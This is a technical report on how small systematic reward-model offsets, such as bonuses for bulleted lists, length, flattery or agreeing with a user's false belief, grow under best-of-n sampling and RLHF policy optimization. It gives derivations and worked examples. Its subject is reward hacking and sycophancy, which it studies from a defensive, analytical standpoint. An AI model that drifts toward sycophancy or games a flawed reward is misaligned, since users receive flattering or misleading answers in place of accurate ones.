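# How small systematic reward offsets grow under best-of-n sampling and policy optimization

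## What a reward offset is and how few rankings it flips

A reward model is a neural network that scores the quality of a response to a prompt with a single number. AI developers use these scores to pick the best of several responses, or to train a language model to write better ones. A reward offset is a systematic error that gives responses with some feature, such as bullet points or agreement with the user, a higher score than their quality justifies. A small offset reverses very few rankings between pairs of responses, but its effect on the language model's output grows under selection and training because both favor the highest-scoring responses.

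### How a reward model enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses reward models, which learn a reward from human preferences that developers then train another model against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. The motive was that reward functions for complex tasks are hard to write, and a system that maximizes a badly written one tends to exploit its loopholes. People can say which of two behaviors they prefer without writing a formula.

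*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarizes the three stages of the pipeline for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example prompts and responses. Human raters then compare responses to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model on the raters' choices. Finally, the developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point. In this setting, researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the policy from which optimization starts.

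The second stage usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it as

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with an equal score, a 73% chance if it leads by one unit, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. The score difference is the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is that chance. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the raters' recorded choices.

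Best-of-n sampling uses the scores without further training. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Selection gets stronger as n increases.

Training changes the policy itself, and KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each response that the new policy writes, one takes the natural logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy; the average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, in units called nats. A policy that uses bullet points in 50% of its responses where the reference policy used them in 10%, and otherwise writes as before, has moved 0.51 nats. RLHF typically maximizes the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. The KL coefficient β is the price of moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. (Some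 papers use β for the inverse.)

PPO, RLOO and GRPO appear often in the RLHF literature. Each makes responses that score above some baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Lambert explains how the three algorithms differ.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a value function, an additional network that predicts the remaining reward, as its baseline. It makes several updates from each batch of responses and clips them, so that a response stops contributing to the updates once its probability has moved a set distance in the desired direction.

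REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the mean score of the others.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score, divides by the group's standard deviation and then clips the updates as PPO does. The division makes a bonus of 0.2 points affect the update strongly when scores are close together and weakly when they are far apart. This is one reason to state an offset in within-prompt standard deviations, the spread of scores among the responses that one policy gives to one prompt.

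### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

Some errors that inflate rewards do no harm. Suppose a reward model adds three points to every response to any question about cooking. Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same because the three points cancel when one reward is subtracted from another. Best-of-n returns the same response, and RLOO and GRPO subtract the three points along with the baseline. Comparisons within prompts can't determine such a constant, so a reward model trained on them has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

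Another kind of shift applies to everything one language model writes. *CHARM* (2025), a study of how to calibrate reward models, calls this "model preference bias". It compared five reward models' scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. The language model Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO received scores far above its standing with human voters, in some cases higher than those of much stronger models. The benchmark paper *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a milder version, in which reward models ranked text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did. Such a shift distorts comparisons between language models, but it cancels when all the candidates come from one policy and the shift is uniform. However, a reward model's only input is text, so the shift must depend on traits of the policy's output. If some responses show those traits more than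 others, part of the shift doesn't cancel.

A feature offset is a bonus that a reward model gives only to responses with a certain feature, such as a bulleted list, an opening compliment or agreement with something the user has said. If q is the true quality of a response, the reward model returns q + δ for responses with the feature and q for the rest. A graded offset grows with the amount of a feature, as when each additional hundred words adds a little more reward. The rest of this report covers these two types because only they can change which of one policy's responses to a prompt ranks first. Existing reward models do have such offsets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features including length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

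Unlike an offset, random scoring error raises one response's score and lowers the next regardless of their features. The same distinction applies to raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters whose judgment varies with stress or fatigue. If those effects are independent and centered on a stable preference, they act like extra label noise, and collecting more labels reduces their influence. If they persistently push judgments in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them and they enter the learned reward, even when the raters never influence one another. That working conditions shift raters' preferences this way is a hypothesis the paper proposes to test, but any bias the raters share would have the same effect on the reward.

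### How a rater's lean becomes an offset

Take pairs of responses that are equally good, where one has a bulleted list and the other does not. Raters with no lean would choose the list half the time. Suppose they choose it 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can reproduce that figure only with a score difference of

ln(0.55/0.45) = ln(1.222) ≈ 0.20,

so the trained reward model scores the list about 0.20 units higher. It has done its job correctly and predicts the raters as well as anything could.

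More data of the same kind makes a reward model more certain to learn the offset. With 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.20, as large as the offset, so the learned offset might by chance be zero or twice as large. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.02 and the model reliably learns the offset.

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), a paper on correcting rater bias in preference training, uses the same model, in which each rater perceives the true reward plus a personal constant for responses with the feature. It proves that if the true reward of every response with the feature rises by some amount and every rater's bias falls by the same amount, the probability of every judgment stays the same. We can therefore learn from the labels how raters differ in their bias, but not whether they choose lists because lists help the reader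 or because they all share a taste for lists. Calling the 0.20 an error requires information from outside the labels, or a decision about what should count as quality.

Raters who disagree produce a smaller offset than their average bias would suggest. In one experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, sixty simulated annotators had a mean bias toward a feature of 1.13 in log-odds, but a group of twenty among them was biased against it. On pairs that differed only in the feature, the pooled votes favored the feature with log-odds of only 0.70.

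The 0.20 offset above, a lean of 55 to 45, is a cautious choice for an example because it is small next to the raw preferences found in a public dataset. Ferrara and colleagues also examined MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgments by 227 human annotators once ties are removed. Responses with Markdown formatting (the markup behind headings, lists and bold type) beat responses without it at log-odds of 0.98. Responses with at least one and a half times as many words as the other response won at log-odds of 0.99. Both figures correspond to winning about 73% of the time and are nearly five times as large as 0.20. However, they mix the annotators' taste with any real advantage of the longer or better organized answer.

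Paired responses in real data are rarely equal in quality, so we also need to know what the reward model learns from all the pairs together. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) answers this for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the argument works for any feature that a response either has or lacks. Only mixed pairs matter, where two responses to the same prompt differ in whether they have the feature. The key quantity is the log-odds that raters choose the response with the feature, averaged over the mixed pairs that the reference policy would produce. Theorem 4 shows that responses with the feature receive the higher mean score exactly when this average is positive. The proof also shows that under Bradley-Terry the average equals the reward gap, which is the mean score of responses with the feature minus the mean score of those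 without it. If the two groups are equally good on average and raters lean toward the feature by 0.20 in log-odds, the reward gap is 0.20. If the groups differ in quality, the gap includes that difference too.

The theorem concerns average log-odds, which can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response with probability 60% in nine mixed pairs out of ten, and with probability 2% in the tenth, where the agreement is grotesque. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 and −3.89, and their weighted average is −0.02, so the agreeing responses get a slightly lower mean score. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible at any win rate below 100%. A survey showing that raters choose longer answers "most of the time" therefore does not establish the sign of the reward gap.

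Their theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score to any response, and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The result can fail when preferences do not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also show that the gap must still be positive under a moderately poor fit if the average log-odds is large enough. The threshold rises with the reward model's error on mixed pairs.

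### The running example and its flip rate

The analysis of selection and training uses one recurring example. A policy answers a prompt, and the true quality of its responses follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One response in ten has a feature unrelated to quality. The reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds δ = 0.2 to the score of every response with the feature. A rater lean of 55 to 45 would produce this offset, since one standard deviation here is one reward unit. If the standard deviation were two reward units, the offset from the same lean would be only 0.1 standard deviations.

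How many pairs does this reward model rank in the wrong order? When both responses have the feature, or neither does, the offset cancels and the ranking is right. Only mixed pairs can go wrong, and among two randomly drawn responses the chance of a mixed pair is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

In a mixed pair, the offset reverses the order only if the response with the feature is worse by less than 0.2. The difference between two independent qualities has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.414. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that the difference falls in that narrow strip is

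Φ(0.2/1.414) − Φ(0) = 0.5562 − 0.5 = 0.0562.

The offset flips about 5.6% of mixed pairs. Mixed pairs make up 18% of all pairs, so the share of all pairs that flip is 0.18 × 0.0562 = 0.0101. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, therefore falls from 100% to about 99%.

Much larger offsets leave accuracy high as well:

| Offset δ, in standard deviations | Mixed pairs that flip | Accuracy over all pairs |
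|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 97.5% |
| 1.0 | 26.0% | 95.3% |
| unlimited | 50.0% | 91.0% |

The bottom row is for a reward model that ranks every response with the feature above every response without it. This model still ranks about 91% of pairs correctly, because 82% of pairs are not mixed and half of the mixed pairs happen to come out right. An offset is even harder to notice when the feature is rare, because fewer pairs are mixed. An offset of δ = 0.2 would flip about one pair in 900 if 1% of responses had the feature, and about one in 36 if half of them did.

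The flipped pairs are also the ones where a mistake does the least harm, because their true qualities differ by less than 0.2, compared with an average difference of 1.13 between two responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking accuracy, the main metric for reward models, gives every misranking the same weight. The paper defines the metric for a prompt with one preferred response and one or more worse ones, and counts a success when the preferred response scores above all the others. With a single worse response, this is pairwise accuracy. The metric also doesn't show that the errors are all in the same direction.

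In practice, evaluators do not observe true quality, so they test against human labels, where the offset is almost undetectable. If raters in the running example followed the Bradley-Terry formula with no lean, a flawless reward model would match a little under three quarters of their choices, because many pairs are close and people judge those inconsistently. The offset would lower that agreement by about 0.05 percentage points. If the test raters had the same 55 to 45 lean as the training raters, the offset would slightly raise agreement.

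Random error of the same size reduces accuracy far more. A reward model with no offset, but with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to each score, would misrank 6.3% of all pairs, six times as many as the feature offset does. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.03 to match the offset's 1%. Noise also misleads selection, which favors responses that the noise happens to overrate, but it gives no feature an advantage.

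A graded offset can flip as many rankings as noise. If length is normally distributed across responses, independently of quality, and the reward model adds 0.2 for each standard deviation of length, the bonus varies across responses just as the noise did and flips the same 6.3% of pairs. Both reward models have a pairwise accuracy of 93.7%, but only the one with the length bonus consistently favors longer answers.

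## Mathematical analysis of best-of-n selection

In the running example, an offset of 0.2 standard deviations flips the winner in one pair of responses in a hundred. Best-of-2 sampling returns the winner of a single random pair, so the share of returned responses with the feature rises by the same amount, from 10% to 11.0%. With more candidates, the winner has to beat all the others, so the effect of the offset depends on how it changes the ranking of the highest-scoring responses.

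### How selection reweights responses

Let U be a response's reward quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. A candidate wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability Uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws can be the winner. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of each response by

n · Uⁿ⁻¹.

Shapira and colleagues derive this weight on the assumption that the top score is never tied, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states it as a ratio of probability densities. At n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 13.8 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely. A median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The weight passes 1 at the 83rd percentile, so responses below that become less likely. At n = 256, only the top 2.2% of responses become more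 likely.

The effect on any property g of a response follows directly. Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues gives it as a covariance:

mean of g after selection − mean of g before = n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where the covariance is taken over responses from the reference policy. (Uⁿ⁻¹ has mean 1/n, which is why the difference reduces to a covariance.) If g is 1 for responses with a feature and 0 for the rest, and a share p of responses has the feature, the right-hand side becomes

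n · p(1 − p) · (mean of Uⁿ⁻¹ with the feature − mean of Uⁿ⁻¹ without it).

A feature becomes more common exactly when responses with it have a higher average weight than responses without it. For large n, almost all of the weight comes from the top few percent of scores, so a feature can become less common even if responses with it have a higher average score.

### The KL bound

The same weights give the KL divergence. The logarithm of a response's probability ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln U. The winner's quantile is the largest of n uniform random numbers, and its logarithm averages −1/n. The KL divergence is then

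ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.84 nats at n = 16 and 4.55 at n = 256. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* attaches a condition to this result: the distribution must have no point masses, meaning that no single response has a positive probability of its own. It also notes that best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, roughly the distance at which OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs on summarization began to lower the true objective.

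A language model violates the condition because every response it can write has positive probability. Many papers nevertheless used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, disprove the equality with a model that has two equally likely responses, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better response with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, because it fails only when all n draws produce the worse one. As n grows, this probability approaches 1 and the policy's KL divergence from the original model approaches, but never exceeds, ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

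They also prove that the formula is always an upper bound. Their construction of the policy suggests why. It lines up all responses from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. Sampling from the reference policy is then equivalent to drawing a uniform number from the interval and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n does the same with the largest of n uniform numbers. The formula is the exact KL divergence between the distributions of these two numbers. Returning only the response discards the number's position within the segment, and discarding information can't increase a KL divergence.

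In this setting, the exact probability of selecting a given response is Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than it and F⁻ is the share that score strictly lower. When each response is improbable, this is nearly the response's original probability times nFⁿ⁻¹. The error in the KL formula is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no version of a long answer is likelier than one in a million, the error at n = 16 is at most about 0.0005 nats. The formula can be loose for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at n ≈ 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

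### How an offset grows

Suppose the winning response in the running example has score s. Selection uses nothing but scores, so the chance that this winner has the feature is the same as for any other response with score s. Responses without the feature have normally distributed scores centered on 0, and those with it have scores centered on δ. The ratio of the two densities at s is

exp(−(s − δ)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(δs − δ²/2).

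Selection multiplies the odds of the feature by this factor, which is close to exp(δs) for small δ. At n = 256 the winning score averages about 2.85, so the factor is exp(0.55) ≈ 1.73. The odds rise from 0.111 to 0.193, so about 16% of selected responses have the feature.

The rate at which s rises with n follows from a classical result used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in best-of-n. The expected maximum of n standard normal variables is at most √(2 ln n) and approaches that value as n grows. The log-odds of the feature therefore grow in proportion to δ√(2 ln n), so doubling the effect requires raising n to roughly the fourth power.

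Winning scores vary from one set of candidates to the next, so the exact share needs an integral over s:

∫ n · p · φ(s − δ) · [(1 − p)Φ(s) + pΦ(s − δ)]ⁿ⁻¹ ds,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. Numerical integration with p = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 gives the last column below. The figures illustrate the mechanism under the example's assumptions and do not describe any particular reward model.

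| n | Average best score without the offset | KL bound, in nats | Share with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 11.0% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.55 | 16.2% |
| 60,000 | 4.28 | 10.0 | 20.5% |

The log-odds shift grows slowly, from 0.34 at n = 16 to 0.84 at n = 60,000, which is close to 16⁴. Under the approximation √(2 ln n), the shift would double over this range. It grows somewhat more than that because the approximation overstates the maximum most when n is small. Larger offsets have a much greater effect because δ is in the exponent. An offset of 0.5 still leaves pairwise accuracy at 97.5% but raises the share to about 30% at n = 256, and an offset of 1.0 raises it to about 60%.

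The offset barely reduces quality. It can change the returned response only by replacing one without the feature with a slightly worse one that has it, so the increase in the feature's share equals the share of prompts on which the response changes, which is 3.5% at n = 16. Each replacement lowers quality by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and by about 0.1 on average. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is 0.004 standard deviations at n = 16 and about 0.01 at n = 60,000, while selection itself raises quality by 1.8 and 4.3. True quality keeps rising with n, so this is policy distortion without overoptimization, and a plot of gold reward against n would not reveal it. The KL divergence would not reveal it either, because the feature's rise from 10% to 20.5% accounts for only 0.05 of the 10 nats at n = 60,000.

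A graded offset, such as the earlier bonus of 0.2 for each standard deviation of length, follows the same rule. The correlation between length and score is 0.2/√1.04 ≈ 0.196, so the winner's length exceeds the average by 0.196 times the expected maximum, in standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 100 words, selection adds about 35 words at n = 16, 55 at n = 256 and 84 at n = 60,000.

These results depend on the normal distribution's upper tail, where scores thin out faster and faster, so a fixed offset matters more at higher scores. If quality instead followed a Laplace distribution, whose tail thins out at a constant rate, the factor would level off at exp(0.28) and the share at about 12.8%, no matter how many candidates one drew. If quality had a ceiling, with many responses close to it, the share would approach 100% as n grew, because only responses with the feature could score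 above the ceiling.

The tails of the error distribution also affect the quality of the selected response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation in which the score is true utility plus an independent error, with n from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials at each setting. With normally distributed error, the utility of the selected response rose steadily with n. The simulation was designed to check for the opposite outcome under heavy-tailed error, where the selected response is increasingly likely to be one with an extreme error as n grows, and its utility can fall back toward the average.

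Real reward scores don't all follow the same distribution. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored thousands of answers per problem with six reward models. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K, the score distributions of correct and of incorrect answers had a long tail of low scores and a compressed top in eleven of twelve cases. With distributions of this shape, an offset would probably grow faster than the calculation for normally distributed scores suggests.

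### Only the order matters, and mostly at the top

Best-of-n selects the candidate with the highest score, regardless of the margin. Adding a constant to every score, doubling the scores, or taking their exponentials preserves their order and so leaves the selected response unchanged.

The same can hold for a feature offset, which is not constant across responses. Suppose a policy gets a set of arithmetic problems right when it writes out its working and only then, and the reward model already scores every right answer above every wrong one. Adding a bonus for written working changes no rankings, so best-of-n would return the same responses whether the bonus was 0.2 or 200. Policy training responds to score differences, so the two bonuses would affect it very differently. A large offset in reward units therefore does not prove that best-of-n selection is distorted. The offset distorts selection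 only if it displaces a response without the feature that would otherwise have ranked first.

Some flips also matter much more than others. If a reward model misranked responses only in the bottom half of the distribution, the errors would affect best-of-16 only when all sixteen candidates came from that half, which happens about once in 65,536 prompts.

Suppose instead that a reward model ranks everything correctly except within the top 1% of responses, where it puts all those with the feature first. One response in ten again has the feature. Two random responses both fall in the top 1% once in 10,000 pairs. In 18% of those pairs, exactly one response has the feature, and the reward model misranks half of these, or nine pairs in a million overall. But best-of-256 draws at least one candidate from the top 1% on 92% of prompts, and the feature's share rises from 10% to 23%. The uniform offset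 of 0.2 misranks a thousand times as many pairs but raises the share by less, even at n = 60,000. No test set of ordinary size would detect nine errors in a million pairs, so an evaluator would have to compare high-scoring responses with each other.

### Rare features

Best-of-n can only select from the responses it draws. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that whether it finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability under the reference policy and on the number of draws. If a share p of responses has the feature, at least one of n candidates has it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The feature's share after selection can't exceed this probability, however large the offset is.

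For a feature that appears in one response in 10,000, the limit is 0.16% at n = 16, 2.5% at n = 256, and 99.8% at n = 60,000. An offset of 0.2 stays far below these limits, raising the share only to about 1.7 in 10,000 at n = 256. An enormous offset would raise the share to the limit at every n. The share would then grow in proportion to n as long as the feature is rare among the candidates, which is far faster than under the square-root law. A developer who tests a reward model with such an enormous offset on 16 candidates per prompt would almost never see the feature, but could still find it in nearly every answer under much stronger selection.

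### Groups with unequal spread

So far the two groups of responses have differed only in their average score. Yano and colleagues analyze the case where their spread differs too. They treat best-of-n on problems with checkable answers as a comparison between the best-scoring correct response and the best-scoring incorrect one. With normal scores, the maximum of a group grows like μ + σ√(2 ln n), where μ is the group's mean and σ its standard deviation. The difference in means matters most when n is small, but the group with the larger σ has the higher maximum once n is large enough.

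The same argument applies to responses with and without a feature. Suppose, in the running example, that there is no offset but the scores of responses with the feature are spread 10% more widely around the same mean. The reward gap is then zero, and a response with the feature wins exactly half of its comparisons with responses that lack it, so the share of selected responses with the feature stays at 10% at n = 2. Numerical integration gives a share of 12.2% at n = 16, 17.5% at n = 256 and 34.7% at n = 60,000. At n = 60,000, the extra spread raises the share far more than the offset of 0.2 does.

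Extra spread can even overcome a penalty. If the reward model also marks responses with the feature down by 0.2, their share first falls to 9.0% at n = 2. It returns to 10% at around n = 60 and reaches about 20% at n = 60,000, almost the same as with a bonus of 0.2. Yano and colleagues offer a formula for the point at which the wider group catches up,

n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

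Here the formula gives n* ≈ 7, which is much too low. It uses only the leading term √(2 ln n), which is inaccurate at small n, and it ignores the relative size of the groups. It is mainly useful for showing how sensitive the turning point is to the difference in means, since doubling that difference raises n* to the fourth power.

Whether the extra spread is a distortion depends on its source. If responses with the feature really vary more in quality, the best of them are the best responses available, and best-of-n should select them. But the reward model may simply score them less reliably. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.46, added only to responses with the feature, would produce the 10% wider spread used above. Noise concentrated on one kind of response makes selection favor that kind even when its average score doesn't change, whereas noise that affects all responses equally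 does not.

Such differences are common among real reward models, at least between right and wrong answers. Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on three combinations of problem set and language model. Correct answers had the higher mean reward in all eighteen cases, but incorrect answers had the larger variance in sixteen. On individual problems, both patterns occurred together about 71% of the time. Nobody has published the same measurements for features such as length or flattery, so it is unknown how often unequal spread drives them.

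### Ties

When all sixteen candidates are equally good, the size of a positive offset does not matter. Without an offset, and with ties broken at random, the selected response has the feature 10% of the time. With any positive offset, even 0.0001, it has the feature whenever at least one candidate does, which is 81% of the time.

Coarse scores often produce exact ties, which are rare with continuous scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyzes a reward model that outputs only 0 or 1 for whether an answer is correct. Once at least one candidate gets a 1, more candidates don't improve accuracy, because the selection among the 1s is arbitrary. If half of all answers are correct, and the reward model passes 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones, then 89% of the answers that pass are correct, and no value of n improves on that. The effect of a feature that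 makes wrong answers more likely to pass is also limited, because the feature's share among the returned responses can't rise above its share among those that pass.

Adding a small style bonus to such a checker changes this. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, the checker makes no mistakes, and one response in ten has a bulleted list, regardless of correctness. With sixteen candidates and no bonus, 10% of the returned answers have a list. A bonus too small to lift any wrong answer above a right one still breaks ties among the right ones in favor of lists, which raises the share of returned answers with a list to 56% without changing accuracy.

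## Mathematical analysis of policy optimization

Best-of-256 raised the feature's share in the running example from 10% to 16%. Training against the same reward model can raise it to 45% or 86%, depending on the KL coefficient β.

### The optimal policy

For one prompt, training with a KL penalty maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all responses y, π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. It adds a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

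r(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the mean of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that it is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, and that it exists only if Z is finite. Z is always finite if the number of possible responses is finite or the scores have an upper limit.

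In the running example, quality q is independent of the feature, so the factor exp(q/β) favors good responses equally whether or not they have the feature. Only responses with the feature get the extra factor exp(δ/β), so the odds of the feature are multiplied by exactly that factor.

| β | Factor on the odds | Share with the feature | KL divergence, in nats | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
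| reference policy | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 12% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 14% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.72 | 23% | 12.6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 | 45% | 50 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 86% | 202 | 20 |

Tilting a standard normal distribution by exp(q/β) moves its mean to 1/β, leaves its spread unchanged, and produces a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats from the original. This gain in quality accounts for nearly all of the KL divergence in the table. At β = 0.1, the rise of the feature from 10% to 45% contributes only 0.4 of the 50 nats.

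For a given β, average quality is 1/β with or without the offset. For a given KL divergence, the offset lowers average quality slightly, by about 0.04 standard deviations at 50 nats. As with best-of-n, a plot of true quality would not show that the feature now appears in almost half of all responses.

The raters' 55-to-45 preference for the feature corresponds to odds of 1.22, so the factor exp(δ/β), by which the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the feature, equals 1.22 to the power 1/β. This is 1.22 at β = 1 and about 7 at β = 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a smaller change in preference, from 50% to 53%, which shifts the score difference by about 0.12. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds by 3.3.

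These figures assume that β and δ are in the same units. If the within-prompt standard deviation is two reward units, a β of 0.1 reward units is 0.05 standard deviations.

### Training and best-of-n at equal KL divergence

Training and selection can be compared at the same distance from the reference policy. For the optimal policy, KL ≈ 1/(2β²), so 1/β ≈ √(2KL) and the factor on the odds is about

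exp(δ√(2KL)).

Best-of-n has nearly the same factor, exp(δs). For large n, the winning score s is close to √(2 ln n) and the KL bound is close to ln n, so s is about √(2KL).

| KL divergence, in nats | n | Share under best-of-n | β | Share under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 16 | 13.5% | 0.52 | 14.0% |
| 4.55 | 256 | 16.2% | 0.33 | 16.9% |
| 10.0 | 60,000 | 20.5% | 0.22 | 21.4% |

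The optimal policy is slightly ahead because no other policy has a higher average score at the same KL divergence. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves a limit that applies to every policy, whatever algorithm produced it. If the reference policy's scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average score can rise by at most σ√(2KL). The exponential tilt reaches this limit when the scores are normal. Fatter tails would raise the limit.

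Training amplifies an offset more than best-of-n does, mainly because it can move the policy further. Best-of-n would need about 10²² candidates per prompt to reach 50 nats, whereas a training run can get there by continuing to update the policy.

The normal distribution is a poor approximation this far from the mean. At β = 0.1, the optimized policy's average response is ten standard deviations better than the reference policy's. If quality were exactly normal, the reference policy would write a response that good about once in 10²³ attempts. A real prompt may have no response that good.

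The factor exp(δ/β) holds for any distribution of quality, normal or not, that is independent of the feature, as long as Z is finite. But the KL divergence at a given β depends on the distribution. Suppose half of all responses are right, with quality +1, and half are wrong, with quality −1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always answers correctly, which contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The feature's share rises to 45% as before, which adds another 0.41 nats. The total KL divergence is 1.1 nats, at which the normal formula predicts a share of only 13%.

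When scores have a ceiling, an offset has a large effect even if the policy moves only a short distance. For the compressed score distributions that Yano and colleagues found, figures based on a normal distribution may well underestimate how much a feature grows per nat.

Longer tails have the opposite effect. If quality followed a Laplace distribution, Z would become infinite at β = 0.71. As β fell towards that value, the KL divergence would grow without limit, but the factor on the odds would only approach exp(0.28). Best-of-n has the same ceiling.

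### When the feature is related to quality

Real features are seldom independent of quality. Shapira and colleagues give an exact result for any property g of a response. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, and after conversion their Theorem 1 reads

mean of g after training − mean of g before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's responses. It has the same form as their result for best-of-n, with exp(r/β) in place of a power of the reward quantile. For a feature that a share p of responses has, the right-hand side becomes

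p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the mean of exp(r/β) among responses with the feature and m₀ is the mean among those without it. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀. This ratio is exp(δ/β) in the running example.

Under weak optimization, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

Cov(g, r)/β = p(1 − p) · (reward gap)/β.

By Theorem 2, the feature becomes more common for large enough β if its covariance with the reward is positive on average across prompts. The approximation works well at β = 1, where it predicts a share of 11.8% and the exact share is 11.9%. At β = 0.1, it predicts 28%, but the exact share is 45%.

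The sign of the reward gap does not settle what happens under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few responses with extremely high scores can dominate m₁ and reverse the direction of the change. The earlier case of unequal spread shows how. If scores are normal within each group, the log-odds of the feature change by

(difference in means)/β + (difference in variances)/(2β²).

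Suppose responses with the feature score 0.2 lower on average, but their scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, compared with 1 for other responses. Policy optimization then makes the feature rarer when β is above 0.525 and more common when β is below it. At β = 0.1, more than 99% of responses have the feature. The reversal occurs at a KL divergence of about 1.9 nats. Best-of-n needs about 60 candidates, or 3.1 nats, to reach the same reversal, because the exponential weight is more sensitive to the upper tail.

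Therefore, no constant correction works at every strength of optimization. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest change to the optimal policy that keeps a feature from becoming more common is to subtract β ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every response with the feature, whenever that quantity is positive. In the running example, the correction is 0.2 at every β. In the unequal-spread case, it is zero at β = 1, 0.85 at β = 0.1, and 1.9 at β = 0.05.

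### Features that are almost always or almost never present

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the change in share is close to zero when the reference policy almost always or almost never shows the feature. If 99% of responses already have it, an offset of 0.2 at β = 0.1 raises the share only to 99.9%. If one response in 1,000 has it, the same offset raises the share to 0.7%. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy is effectively protected if it is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes.

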